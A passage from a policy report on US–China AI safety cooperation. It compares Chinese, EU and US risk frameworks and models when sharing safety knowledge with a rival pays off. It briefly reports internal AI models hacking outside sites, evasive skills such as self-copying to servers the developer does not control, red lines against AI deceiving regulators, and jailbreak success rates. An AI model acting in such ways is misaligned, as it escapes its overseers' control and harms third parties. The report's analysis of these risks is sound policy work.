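Grading an overlap as strong or moderate takes judgment, and the paper does not calculate how often its two graders agreed before discussing their differences. Suppose two people grade the 20 categories in the table and agree on 14 of them. If each calls half the categories moderate, a quarter strong and a quarter weak, they would agree on 37.5 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance, would be (0.70 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375), or 0.52, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Without such a figure, it is hard to know whether another team would have put reliability and robustness in different rows. The paper also notes uncertainty about whether Chinese sources defined robustness as NIST does. The large contrasts, such as the one over persuasion, are more reliable than the exact grades.

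A bigger problem is that the Chinese and American documents come from different kinds of institutions. Chinese companies produced 13 of the 30 Chinese texts and 48 per cent of the Chinese quotations. On the American side, companies supplied 12 per cent and the executive branch 85 per cent. So in places the study compares Chinese companies with the American government. This probably makes the overlap between governments look larger than it is, because Chinese companies read American work on safety. Tencent's white paper, for example, refers to American model evaluations. The study defends the comparison on the grounds that large companies help to write standards and advise on policy. That is true in both countries, but it doesn't make a company's white paper a government position.

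Drawing Chinese documents from a report about AI safety may also have favoured texts that take safety seriously.

Much of the American evidence comes from President Biden's executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, after the paper's analysis was finished. The paper defends its findings by citing continuity between administrations on chip controls, standards and limited talks with China. But some findings depend on the order more than others. NIST's definitions of reliability and transparency came from elsewhere, while the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations was part of the order and was rescinded with it.

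### Shared words and shared aims

Siddiqui and colleagues caution that talks are not necessarily most valuable on topics where countries appear to agree. The agreement itself may not be real, since two governments can use a word in the same way and want different things from it. The clearest case is the theft of model weights. The United States and China both want to prevent it, but an American official asked to name a likely thief might well name China. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore suggest discussing thieves that both governments fear, such as non-state actors with strong hacking skills.

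Language adds to the difficulty because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The official bilingual edition of China's latest AI framework, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), translates *anquan* as "safety" in the title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. An agreement on "AI safety" could therefore cover political stability in one version and reliable software in the other, even if the translator made no mistake.

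"Loss of control" is also ambiguous. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the phrase for AI in Chinese writing, so it had to work from the general meaning of control. It distinguishes a machine that stops following its rules from people who lose the ability to manage it. A test for one would not necessarily detect the other.

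China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies", because the Communist Party's political goals remain central. The article still supports dialogue on catastrophic risks. Its objection is a good reason to keep censorship out of an exchange on testing. It is a weaker reason to avoid discussing risks such as biological weapons, because a model's refusal to help with them protects people in other countries too, even if the government wants that refusal for its own reasons.

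### Chinese texts since the study

In September 2025, TC260 and China's computer emergency centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as a significant change. The framework covers nearly 30 risks, including terrorists using AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Under the framework, developers should keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training. It also covers loss of human control and proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

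The same text also discussed risks from open-weight models, which Sheehan and Singer had not seen an authoritative Chinese document do before. The drafters feared that criminals could use such models to train malicious ones, and that a flaw in a base model would spread to everything built on it. They proposed only that developers assess these flaws more thoroughly, a response Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

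Framework 2.0 is non-binding guidance. It grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the 2024 version to a declaration and Framework 2.0 to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life.

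Guidance can become binding faster in China than in the United States. Within four months of the first framework's release, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. But Sheehan and Singer stress that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that priority to change. The document from which TC260 had removed chemical and biological weapons during drafting became a national standard in 2025 and took effect that November. In CSET's English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the editors doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

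Other Chinese texts from late 2025 show uneven concern about extreme risks. The government's arms control white paper discussed AI together with dual-use chemicals but did not address other CBRN risks or AI-assisted hacking, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* noted. A large state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but gave it a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term.

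By September 2026, Chinese documents were placing more emphasis on the risks of autonomous AI. In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It expects automated cyberattacks to change the balance between attack and defence, and calls for vigilance about models that improve themselves faster than people can foresee or control. A new appendix is devoted to the risks of AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) also reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks. Siddiqui and colleagues had found far more about autonomy in American documents than in Chinese ones, so the gap has narrowed, at least on paper.

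China seems to have written Framework 3.0 mainly for its own regulators and developers, though its release ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington might suggest an American audience. Officials released it at the opening of China's annual Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Sheehan and Singer had treated the same domestic event as a sign that Framework 2.0 was mainly for Chinese regulators and developers.

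Company practice lags behind these texts. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results with any release in the preceding year, according to Concordia AI figures cited in Thorbecke (2026), *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*.

### The Shanghai framework

The Chinese document closest to Western company policies is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 as a model for developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains how its thresholds work. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and more oversight before work on it continues. If it crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict its release or stop developing it. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread,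 and the framework names public benchmarks to test for this. This red line is much closer to the American idea of added capability than CAICT's list of forbidden content was.

The laboratory then applied the framework to existing models. The first edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests in seven areas of risk, in which no model crossed a red line. Most models reached the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none did for cyber offence. A leading Chinese laboratory was therefore measuring persuasion, and finding it the most pressing of its results, a year after Siddiqui and colleagues had found little recognition of the topic in China. The updated edition (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers five areas and keeps both cyber offence and persuasion.

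The laboratory is not a regulator, but it has some influence on regulators. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs an expert group whose vice-chairs include people from the computer emergency centre, CAICT and a research institute of the police ministry. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he suggested exploring ways for countries to recognize each other's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. This would require countries to agree on what a test measures, which takes more than a shared list of topics.

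In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, extended the approach to open-weight models in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Z.AI publishes its own weights and helped write the framework, so it may be more persuasive to other Chinese developers than advice from abroad would be.

### The European Union and the United States

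The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the clearest list of topics. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess their most capable models for four risks: cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control and harmful manipulation. *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy from METR, an American organization that tests AI models, shows how an imaginary developer could do this. The policy draws mainly on the Code's third draft and is available in English, French and simplified Chinese. In a later version (2025), the developer checks each model for the same four risks and then looks for others that could cause large-scale harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society.

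The EU went further than either the American or the Chinese government by giving manipulation the same standing as weapons and hacking. The Shanghai framework comes closest to the EU's list of topics, so judging by the documents alone, a European official might find more to discuss with a Chinese laboratory than with the White House.

American policy has narrowed since the Biden administration. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, kept national-security testing and asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for cyber and CBRN risks. It also called for research into making AI systems easier to interpret and control. It covered manipulation less fully, addressing deepfakes offered as evidence in court but telling NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI risk framework, the source of much of the American evidence on transparency and reliability. The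 plan also aimed to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, which shows that a shared list of risks is weak evidence of willingness to cooperate.

The U.S. executive order of June 2026 is even narrower. Its text in the Federal Register is almost entirely about cyber risk. It directs agencies to bring defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It does not address CBRN weapons, manipulation or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. The order's classified tests and voluntary access period also limit what Americans can tell foreigners.

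A Chinese official who looked in the order for common topics would find only hacking. That doesn't prove the United States is indifferent to other risks, since the Energy Department was already testing models for nuclear risks and an order about cybersecurity need not repeat that. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan (Iris) Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticizes the order's classified tests on domestic grounds, because the NSA's director both sets the threshold and applies it, and no outsider can catch an error. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres check the standards. Such centres might also be able to explain American methods abroad without revealing a classified score, though the paper does not propose this.

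### Twenty-four countries

Most states have neither a frontier developer nor a national framework as detailed as China's. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives some idea of their position. Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the programme behind it, with contributors from Chinese technology companies, European research groups and African and Arab regional bodies. The report's survey of 24 countries is more useful than its recommendations, which are unsurprising given that the World Internet Conference is based in Beijing and favours coordinated governance.

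A study using public information up to August 2026 assessed each country against 22 indicators. Most countries were fairly well prepared in institutions and organization, but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance with the rules. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study warns against treating the results as a ranking, and public documents can miss what a government does in private. Still, the low figure for incident reporting suggests that many countries would gain more from another government's methods and warnings than from another statement of principles.

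The same report treats criminal misuse, threats to information integrity and critical system failures as the most urgent current risks. It does not dismiss catastrophic risks, including loss of control, but says that too little is known about what would trigger them. Cyber risk fits easily within the urgent categories, and manipulation is partly covered by information integrity.

### What experts have agreed

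Scientists from rival countries have agreed on a list of dangers more easily than their governments have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has chapters on influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, as well as everyday problems such as unreliable systems and effects on jobs. Scientists who agree that a risk deserves a chapter may still disagree about how large it is.

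The Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 researchers from 11 countries prepared at a conference in April 2025, covers research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. The participants looked for research that competing companies and countries would benefit from sharing. Such research is a more practical basis for an exchange than agreement about which danger is worst.

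The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track II series between Chinese and Western scientists, have produced the firmest wording. Their 2023 Ditchley statement called for coordinated global action. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five red lines for AI systems: copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously, and deceiving their designers or regulators. The list did not include persuasion of the public. Siddiqui and colleagues see the red lines as a sign that the two governments could also agree on which domains to test and on critical thresholds.

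This evidence is less independent than the number of documents suggests. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the International Dialogues. Siddiqui's co-author Stephen Clare became lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*. Concordia AI supplied a source list for the study and helped to write the Shanghai framework, and one of its staff contributed to the safety report. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University helped to convene the International Dialogues and contributed to the World Internet Conference report. People who work together for years tend to use the same categories. Their agreement shows that Chinese and Western specialists can share a vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence that ministries in Washington and Beijing would adopt it.

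### Topics by text

In the table, "requires" means that a text calls for a specific test, limit or safeguard, whether or not it is legally binding. "Mentions" means that the topic appears without such a demand. China's entry on manipulation is based on a warning in Framework 2.0, quoted by China Daily, that human-like AI products can make users emotionally dependent and so shape their behaviour.

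| Text | Legal force | Cyber misuse | CBRN | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Voluntary, tied to law | Requires | Requires | Requires | Requires |
| China's Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0, 2025–26 | Guidance | Mentions | Requires | Requires | Mentions |
| Shanghai–Concordia framework, 2025 | Voluntary | Requires | Requires | Requires | Requires |
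| US action plan, 2025 | Policy plan | Requires | Requires | Mentions | Mentions |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Binds agencies | Requires | Omits | Omits | Omits |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | None | Mentions | Mentions | Mentions | Mentions |
| International Dialogues, Beijing, 2024 | None | Requires | Requires | Requires | Omits |

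## When a rival gains from sharing safety knowledge, and what it risks

Two governments can fear the same danger and still have good reasons not to discuss it with each other. A test of an AI model's hacking skill may show a rival how to bring out that skill in its own model, and a safeguard that prevents accidents may also make the rival's model more useful. Theorists have worked out some conditions under which sharing is still worthwhile. Nobody has measured the quantities in those conditions, so the theory is more useful for identifying what a government needs to estimate than for deciding what it should do.

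### Why rivals cooperate at all

Bucknall and colleagues give four reasons. The first is that neither side can manage some risks alone, including cross-border crime and dangers that remain unless both sides act. Their example is the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, which would protect neither country much if only one kept to it.

A leader may also share safety technology because it wants its rival to be safer, as the United States did in the early 1960s when it described nuclear weapon locks to the Soviet Union. Those locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons, but many AI safety techniques can't be explained without revealing something about the AI systems themselves.

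Rivals also cooperate to reduce uncertainty, since a government that cannot see what its rival is doing tends to plan for the worst. With AI, it is less clear that more information helps. IAPS compares two formal models of technology races. Disclosure makes the race more dangerous in the older model, but in the newer one it does so only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Countries may compete less if they discover they are far apart, but may drop precautions to get ahead if they discover they are nearly level.

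The last reason is to pool costs, as with the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project. ITER is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues note that private fusion companies may overtake it. This seems the weakest reason to cooperate on AI safety at present, because the leading companies can pay for their own tests.

Scientists have their own reasons to collaborate and have not waited for governments. American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do. In data that end before 2023, China was the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers from 2017 onward. Jointly written papers therefore already contain some of the knowledge that an official might hesitate to share with a rival.

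### When sharing pays

Suppose two countries, Alder and Birch, are rivals. Alder's engineers have found a way to detect and remove a fault that can make a model attack computers without being told to. Birch's main developer does not know the method. Alder estimates a 4 per cent chance of a serious accident in Birch over the next year, or 3 per cent if Birch adopts the method. An accident would cost Alder $200 billion, because the attack would spread to its networks. Explaining the method would cost Alder $1.5 billion, because it would also show Birch how to get more work out of its model.

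Alder should share if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an accident in Birch before and after sharing, L is Alder's own loss from the accident, and C is the cost of what Alder reveals. Here the left side is (0.04 − 0.03) × $200 billion, or $2 billion, so sharing leaves Alder $0.5 billion better off.

The calculation leaves out Birch's losses and anything Birch might offer in return. Alder has to believe that Birch will use the method, but it doesn't have to like Birch or believe its promises. If Birch ignores the method or already has something as good, the chance of an accident doesn't fall and Alder loses $1.5 billion for nothing. Sharing is also pointless if the accident would do no damage outside Birch.

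Sheehan (2026) offers a similar rule of thumb in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. If "safer" means a lower chance of an accident, 25 per cent is the fall from 4 to 3 in the example. The trade is then good for Alder if Birch's 2 per cent gain in capability costs Alder less than $2 billion. In a close military race, it might cost much more.

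Either superpower could be Birch. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), Christina Knight and Scott Singer cite American government research on R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When tested with standard tricks for getting around safeguards, it gave harmful answers 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for similar American models. The model is old now, but the result suggests how much room for improvement there can be.

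The most alarming accidents of 2026, however, involved American companies. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organizations' sites, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The think tank's analysts suspect that Chinese leaders fear a rushed release by an American company more than anything their own companies might do. If so, Beijing faces a similar calculation about sharing safety knowledge, since it would want American AI to be safer.

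### A safer rival may take more risk

The example assumes that Birch keeps behaving as before. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), drops that assumption. In its model, two states compete to be first to use a powerful technology, and each learns more about it over time, at an uncertain rate. In every period, a state can wait, use a version it understands well, or use a more capable version that is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. Better safety knowledge makes each version less dangerous, but it also makes the riskier versions more attractive, an effect called risk compensation.

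Suppose Birch can release a cautious version of its model, worth $50 billion to it, or a bold version worth $80 billion. The chance of an accident is 4 per cent with the cautious version and 12 per cent with the bold one, and an accident would cost Birch $400 billion. After subtracting the expected cost of an accident, the cautious version is worth 50 − 0.04 × 400, or $34 billion. The table shows the same calculation for other cases. In the last two rows, Birch is more hostile to Alder and values the bold version at $120 billion.

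| Case | Cautious version ($ billion) | Bold version ($ billion) | Birch releases | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | 34 | 32 | Cautious | 4% |
| Method cuts both risks by a quarter | 38 | 44 | Bold | 9% |
| Method cuts both risks by three-quarters | 46 | 68 | Bold | 3% |
| Hostile Birch, before sharing | 34 | 72 | Bold | 12% |
| Hostile Birch, risks cut by a quarter | 38 | 84 | Bold | 9% |

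Now a method that cuts the risks by a quarter more than doubles the chance of an accident, because Birch switches to the bold version. Alder's expected loss rises by $10 billion, on top of what it gave away. A cut of less than about 6 per cent would not tempt Birch to switch, so it would make Alder slightly safer. If Birch does switch, the method makes Alder safer only if it cuts the risks by more than two-thirds. If Birch is hostile, even the one-quarter cut makes Alder safer, because Birch was going to release the bold version anyway.

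Stafford and colleagues reach the same results in general form. Small safety gains can raise the total risk, but gains beyond a certain point always lower it. When the rivals are more hostile, a smaller gain is enough to reach that point, so a bitter rival can be a better recipient of safety knowledge than a moderately cautious one. Hostility itself never lowers the chance of disaster in the model, and often raises it.

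Having only two versions exaggerates the jump. With many versions to choose from, Birch would probably make a smaller move and give up part of the safety gain. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a related model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two others, compares the effect to seat belts. Drivers who wear them may drive a little faster, but the belts still save lives. Competition strengthens the effect and can eliminate the whole gain. Total risk rises only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the race rewards performance in one particular way, a combination Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice. The Alder example makes the first of these assumptions, since the method works as well on the bold version as on the cautious one.

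The kind of knowledge shared probably matters too. A safeguard makes a bold release less dangerous, while a test may only show that the release is more dangerous than the developer thought, which is a reason for caution. IAPS expects good evaluations to reduce accidents because few developers would knowingly release a dangerous system. This suggests that a government worried about risk compensation should be more willing to share tests than safeguards, although tests are often more sensitive.

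A further result is that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or far apart, the one behind does not gamble on a risky technology, and the shared risk would rise if it caught up. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, the one behind cuts corners, and the risk falls when it catches up. The example is therefore too simple in counting any help to Birch's capabilities as part of the cost C to Alder, since some help might make a desperate rival less likely to cut corners. It is hard to tell which case describes the United States and China, although the short lag of the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, suggests that the gap is not large.

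There is some evidence that people behave roughly as these models assume. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after a competitor had done so. Their willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not significantly predict their unsafe choices once the analysis accounted for the history of the game. The players were not governments, but the result supports the idea that a state's precautions depend partly on what it believes about its rival's.

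Trager has also studied sharing as part of a bargain, in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022). In the paper's model, the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Paying the laggard in money would not work, because the laggard can foresee that the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats, so both have a reason to comply even if neither can monitor the other perfectly. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. This paper is also a preliminary draft, its model does not include safety research, and most current proposals for the US-China dialogue reject this kind of bargain.

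### What cooperation gives away

Bucknall and colleagues examine the risks in most detail, considering four ways that cooperation on safety research could hurt a state. It could advance the most capable models everywhere, including dangerous abilities that the state would rather keep to itself. It could help the rival more than the state. It could expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a power grid. It could also give a malicious partner a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

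They rate these risks for four areas of research.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

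Verification means checking an existing claim, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. The parties can restrict the check to facts they have agreed to disclose, so it need not reveal how to build a better model. An inspector in a data centre might still notice how its security works, and a partner might build a flaw into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

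Protocols are written procedures, such as a safety framework or a definition of an AI incident. They are the easiest area for rivals to cooperate on because they mostly record what all parties already know and do not require access to anyone else's model. Their weakness is political, since states and companies have long used standards bodies to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues think protocols could even cover the protection of model weights, as long as the parties discuss general requirements and do not reveal their own defences.

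Bucknall and colleagues define infrastructure as the computers and software that safety researchers use. Much of it can serve other purposes. A partner could use a shared computing cluster to train a dangerous model as easily as to study one, although the other partners would have a better chance of noticing. General testing software carries much less risk. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, two toolkits for running evaluations, are already public.

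Evaluators who share elicitation techniques, which are methods for bringing out a model's abilities, can end up improving a rival's product. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, began as a way to get better answers and is now part of how some models work. A test for hacking or weapons skill may also contain expert knowledge of those subjects. Tests for bias or false statements have neither problem. Writing a benchmark together is fairly safe, while joint testing may require one side to give the other access to an unreleased model.

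The ratings are the researchers' judgments and come with no probabilities. None is higher than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues stress that the harder areas remain open to cooperation. They also say they did not investigate the benefits of cooperating in each area, so in terms of the Alder example, they estimate C but not the other side of the inequality.

That gap matters most for protocols. If a protocol records only what both countries already know, sharing it carries little risk, but adopting it may not make an accident much less likely. A shared definition of an incident is an exception, because an alert channel is of little use without one. Evaluations could be risky to share but worth it. The ranking therefore shows that the exchange on testing that Bessent expects will need more care than a common glossary, but not whether it is a good idea.

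### What delegates can discuss without leaks

IAPS distinguishes two kinds of leak that officials may fear: proliferation, in which a rival learns how to build a more dangerous system, and unintended capabilities disclosure, in which a rival learns how capable a country's systems already are. A delegate can cause the second kind without revealing anything technical. If an American mentions that a company has begun red-teaming for a particular weapon skill, the Chinese side may infer that the company has a model with that skill. They could infer the same from a sudden increase in precautions.

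In the IAPS brief, Guest and Williams still find many topics suitable for dialogue. Delegates can compare national regulation, discuss how an accident might happen, or work out what respecting an agreed red line would mean. They can exchange ideas on keeping dangerous models from third countries, provided nobody describes how a particular company guards its weights. Some technical work is also suitable because it does little to make models more useful. One example is anomaly detection, which identifies when a system is behaving strangely. Another is research on what happens when many AI systems interact, which no country can fully handle alone because the systems will have different owners.

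IAPS separates tests of offensive skills, such as helping to build a biological weapon, from tests of evasive skills, such as a model copying itself to a server its developer does not control. A country gains little by using an evasive model against an enemy, since the model would escape its owner's control first. IAPS therefore suggests sharing technical details only for tests of evasive skills. Sharing even these details carries some risk, because a method for drawing out independent behaviour could help a rival build better AI agents.

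Knight and Singer propose a different limit in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*. They would let the two countries discuss tests for almost any extreme danger, including biological ones, but only how to run them. For example, a study might have volunteers with different levels of training attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one, some with a model's help and some without. Officials could compare laboratory safety rules and ways of choosing the stand-in task, but would not share the prompts that got the most help out of the model or the point at which its knowledge becomes dangerous. On safeguards, they could discuss filters and limits on use, but nothing that requires access to a model's inner workings.

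This second line fits the current agenda better. Bessent has said he worries that criminals and terrorists will get hold of powerful models, and a dialogue limited to evasive skills would barely address that. But "how" and "what" are hard to separate in conversation. For example, an expert who explains why a study needed 40 volunteers rather than 10 reveals something about the size of the effect.

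All these limits have drawbacks. IAPS acknowledges that talks would be more productive if participants could describe problems they had seen in unreleased models, but it does not try to weigh that benefit against the risk of leaks.

### How far the dialogue should go

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), makes the most modest proposal. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test for and reduce a few risks: hacking, weapons, and failures such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. Chip controls, limits on open-weight models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda, although the experts could discuss how to make open models more secure.

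MacCarthy and Schonander consider two other proposals too ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines can come later, if the exchange builds enough confidence. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each government announced a policy it wanted anyway, so the two sides had to negotiate only when and how to announce it.

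Even governments willing to act anyway can have reason to meet. In the Alder example, Birch may want to prevent accidents and simply not know the method. A more serious objection to the talks is that leaving limits on open weights off the agenda excludes the release decision that most affects whether non-state actors can obtain a model. MacCarthy and Schonander answer that Beijing would see such limits as an attempt to hold back its industry, and that Washington encourages open models at home. Both points are true, but neither reduces the risk that non-state actors will obtain a model.

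Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel." Each country would take precautions for its own reasons, and the talks would also let each learn how seriously the other takes a given risk. An American expert who questions a Chinese counterpart for an afternoon can usually tell whether the other side has thought hard about a problem. This builds confidence in the other side's understanding without requiring trust in its intentions. Sheehan thinks both countries would learn from each other, because Chinese regulators have four years' experience of registering and testing models.

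The main doubt about parallel progress is that it leaves both countries free to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the companies race and 69 months under a common rule on research effort. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent in the race and 4.1 per cent under the rule. If the companies keep racing but all raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance falls only to 53.6 per cent. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

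Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. An exchange of test methods between governments would presumably not slow it either. The percentages deserve little weight, because the 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan calls them illustrative. The model also leaves out governments. Its more durable point is that better safety work does not in itself slow development. Sheehan accepts that parallel progress may not be enough, but does not believe binding rules are possible now.

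The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to discuss the speed of AI development directly. Before the September meetings, it proposed that they set up an emergency line, define which AI dangers count as a "genuine security threat", and form a working group on how testing and restrictions could slow the most advanced AI development. It also wanted a statement by both presidents and a joint declaration that research on keeping AI under control should be public. It drew support from an open letter from more than 1,300 AI company employees urging Washington to back international efforts to pace frontier AI development.

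Bessent had already rejected a pause, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The think tank's analysts found this hopeful because his objection depends on what China will do and could lapse if China agreed to act. They also point to a post by China Central Television that many observers took as a signal of Beijing's terms. It called for separating real security threats from technological competition, and for proof that any rules would bind American companies too. The September texts contain no commitment on speed.

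Critics object that nobody could monitor a slowdown. This is a serious problem today because methods for checking how a country uses its AI chips are at an early stage, according to Bucknall and colleagues. But they also rate verification among the easier areas for rivals to work on together, so the two countries could develop ways to verify a slowdown before deciding whether to agree to one.

The proposal to publish safety research deserves more doubt than it usually gets. The Center for American Progress recommends it even if only the United States complies, because it argues that better alignment (making a model pursue the goals its makers intend) gives nobody a lasting advantage. Bucknall and colleagues and IAPS both cite training models on human feedback as a counterexample, since it began partly as safety research and also made models more useful. One-sided publication can still be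 worthwhile, as it was for Alder, but the case for it has to be made separately for each technique.

### China as the main risk

Some American policymakers reject the premise of all these proposals because they see China as the chief danger in AI. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, set out their argument in the newsletter ChinaTalk before the September summit. They argue that Beijing has little reason to concede anything in talks and may want the talks mainly to look responsible or to delay binding measures. It may also mean something different by words like "secure and controllable". They also hold Beijing's record against it, citing a 2015 agreement in which the two countries pledged not to support the theft of trade secrets through hacking for commercial advantage. The agreement did not last long, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

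Kimmel accepts most of this but doesn't think it rules out cooperation. Disputes over chips already have their own channel. The American and Chinese governments will never agree on censorship, and Washington can only prepare its own countermeasures. But other dangers would hurt both countries, and refusing to discuss them does nothing to contain China.

In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials make the more hard-headed case that the talks offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This should appeal to hawks, but Chinese delegates will be trying just as hard to learn about the United States. Perhaps the most persuasive reply comes from McGuire, who wants much tighter export controls but, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, holds that these would not preclude cooperation on safety.

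People who have negotiated with China are less hopeful than AI specialists about what talks can achieve. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial AI dialogues to rate 12 topics for feasibility and value. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials thought productive talks more likely than not on only two topics: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value across both groups, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, biosecurity controls and non-state actors also ranked near the top. The sample was very small, and its 13 members were drawn largely from one diplomat's contacts. Still, some of the topics they rated highly are ones where Bucknall and colleagues would expect evaluations to expose secrets, which is another reason for talks to cover how to run such tests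 but not what the tests contain.

The hawks' point about broken promises is a stronger objection to some forms of cooperation than to others. The 2015 agreement depended on each side's restraint, which the other could not observe. A slowdown would have the same weakness until someone can verify it. Sharing a test method relies less on trust, because the country that receives it can try it on its own models and see whether it finds anything.

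## Cyber risks from AI: what the evidence shows and what can be shared

Some AI models can now carry out much of a cyberattack on their own, and software makers can use the same skill to find and fix flaws in their own products. This makes hacking awkward to discuss with a rival. Even so, since the spring of 2026, the case for including hacking in the US-China talks has been stronger than for any other risk.

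### How hacking reached the top of the agenda

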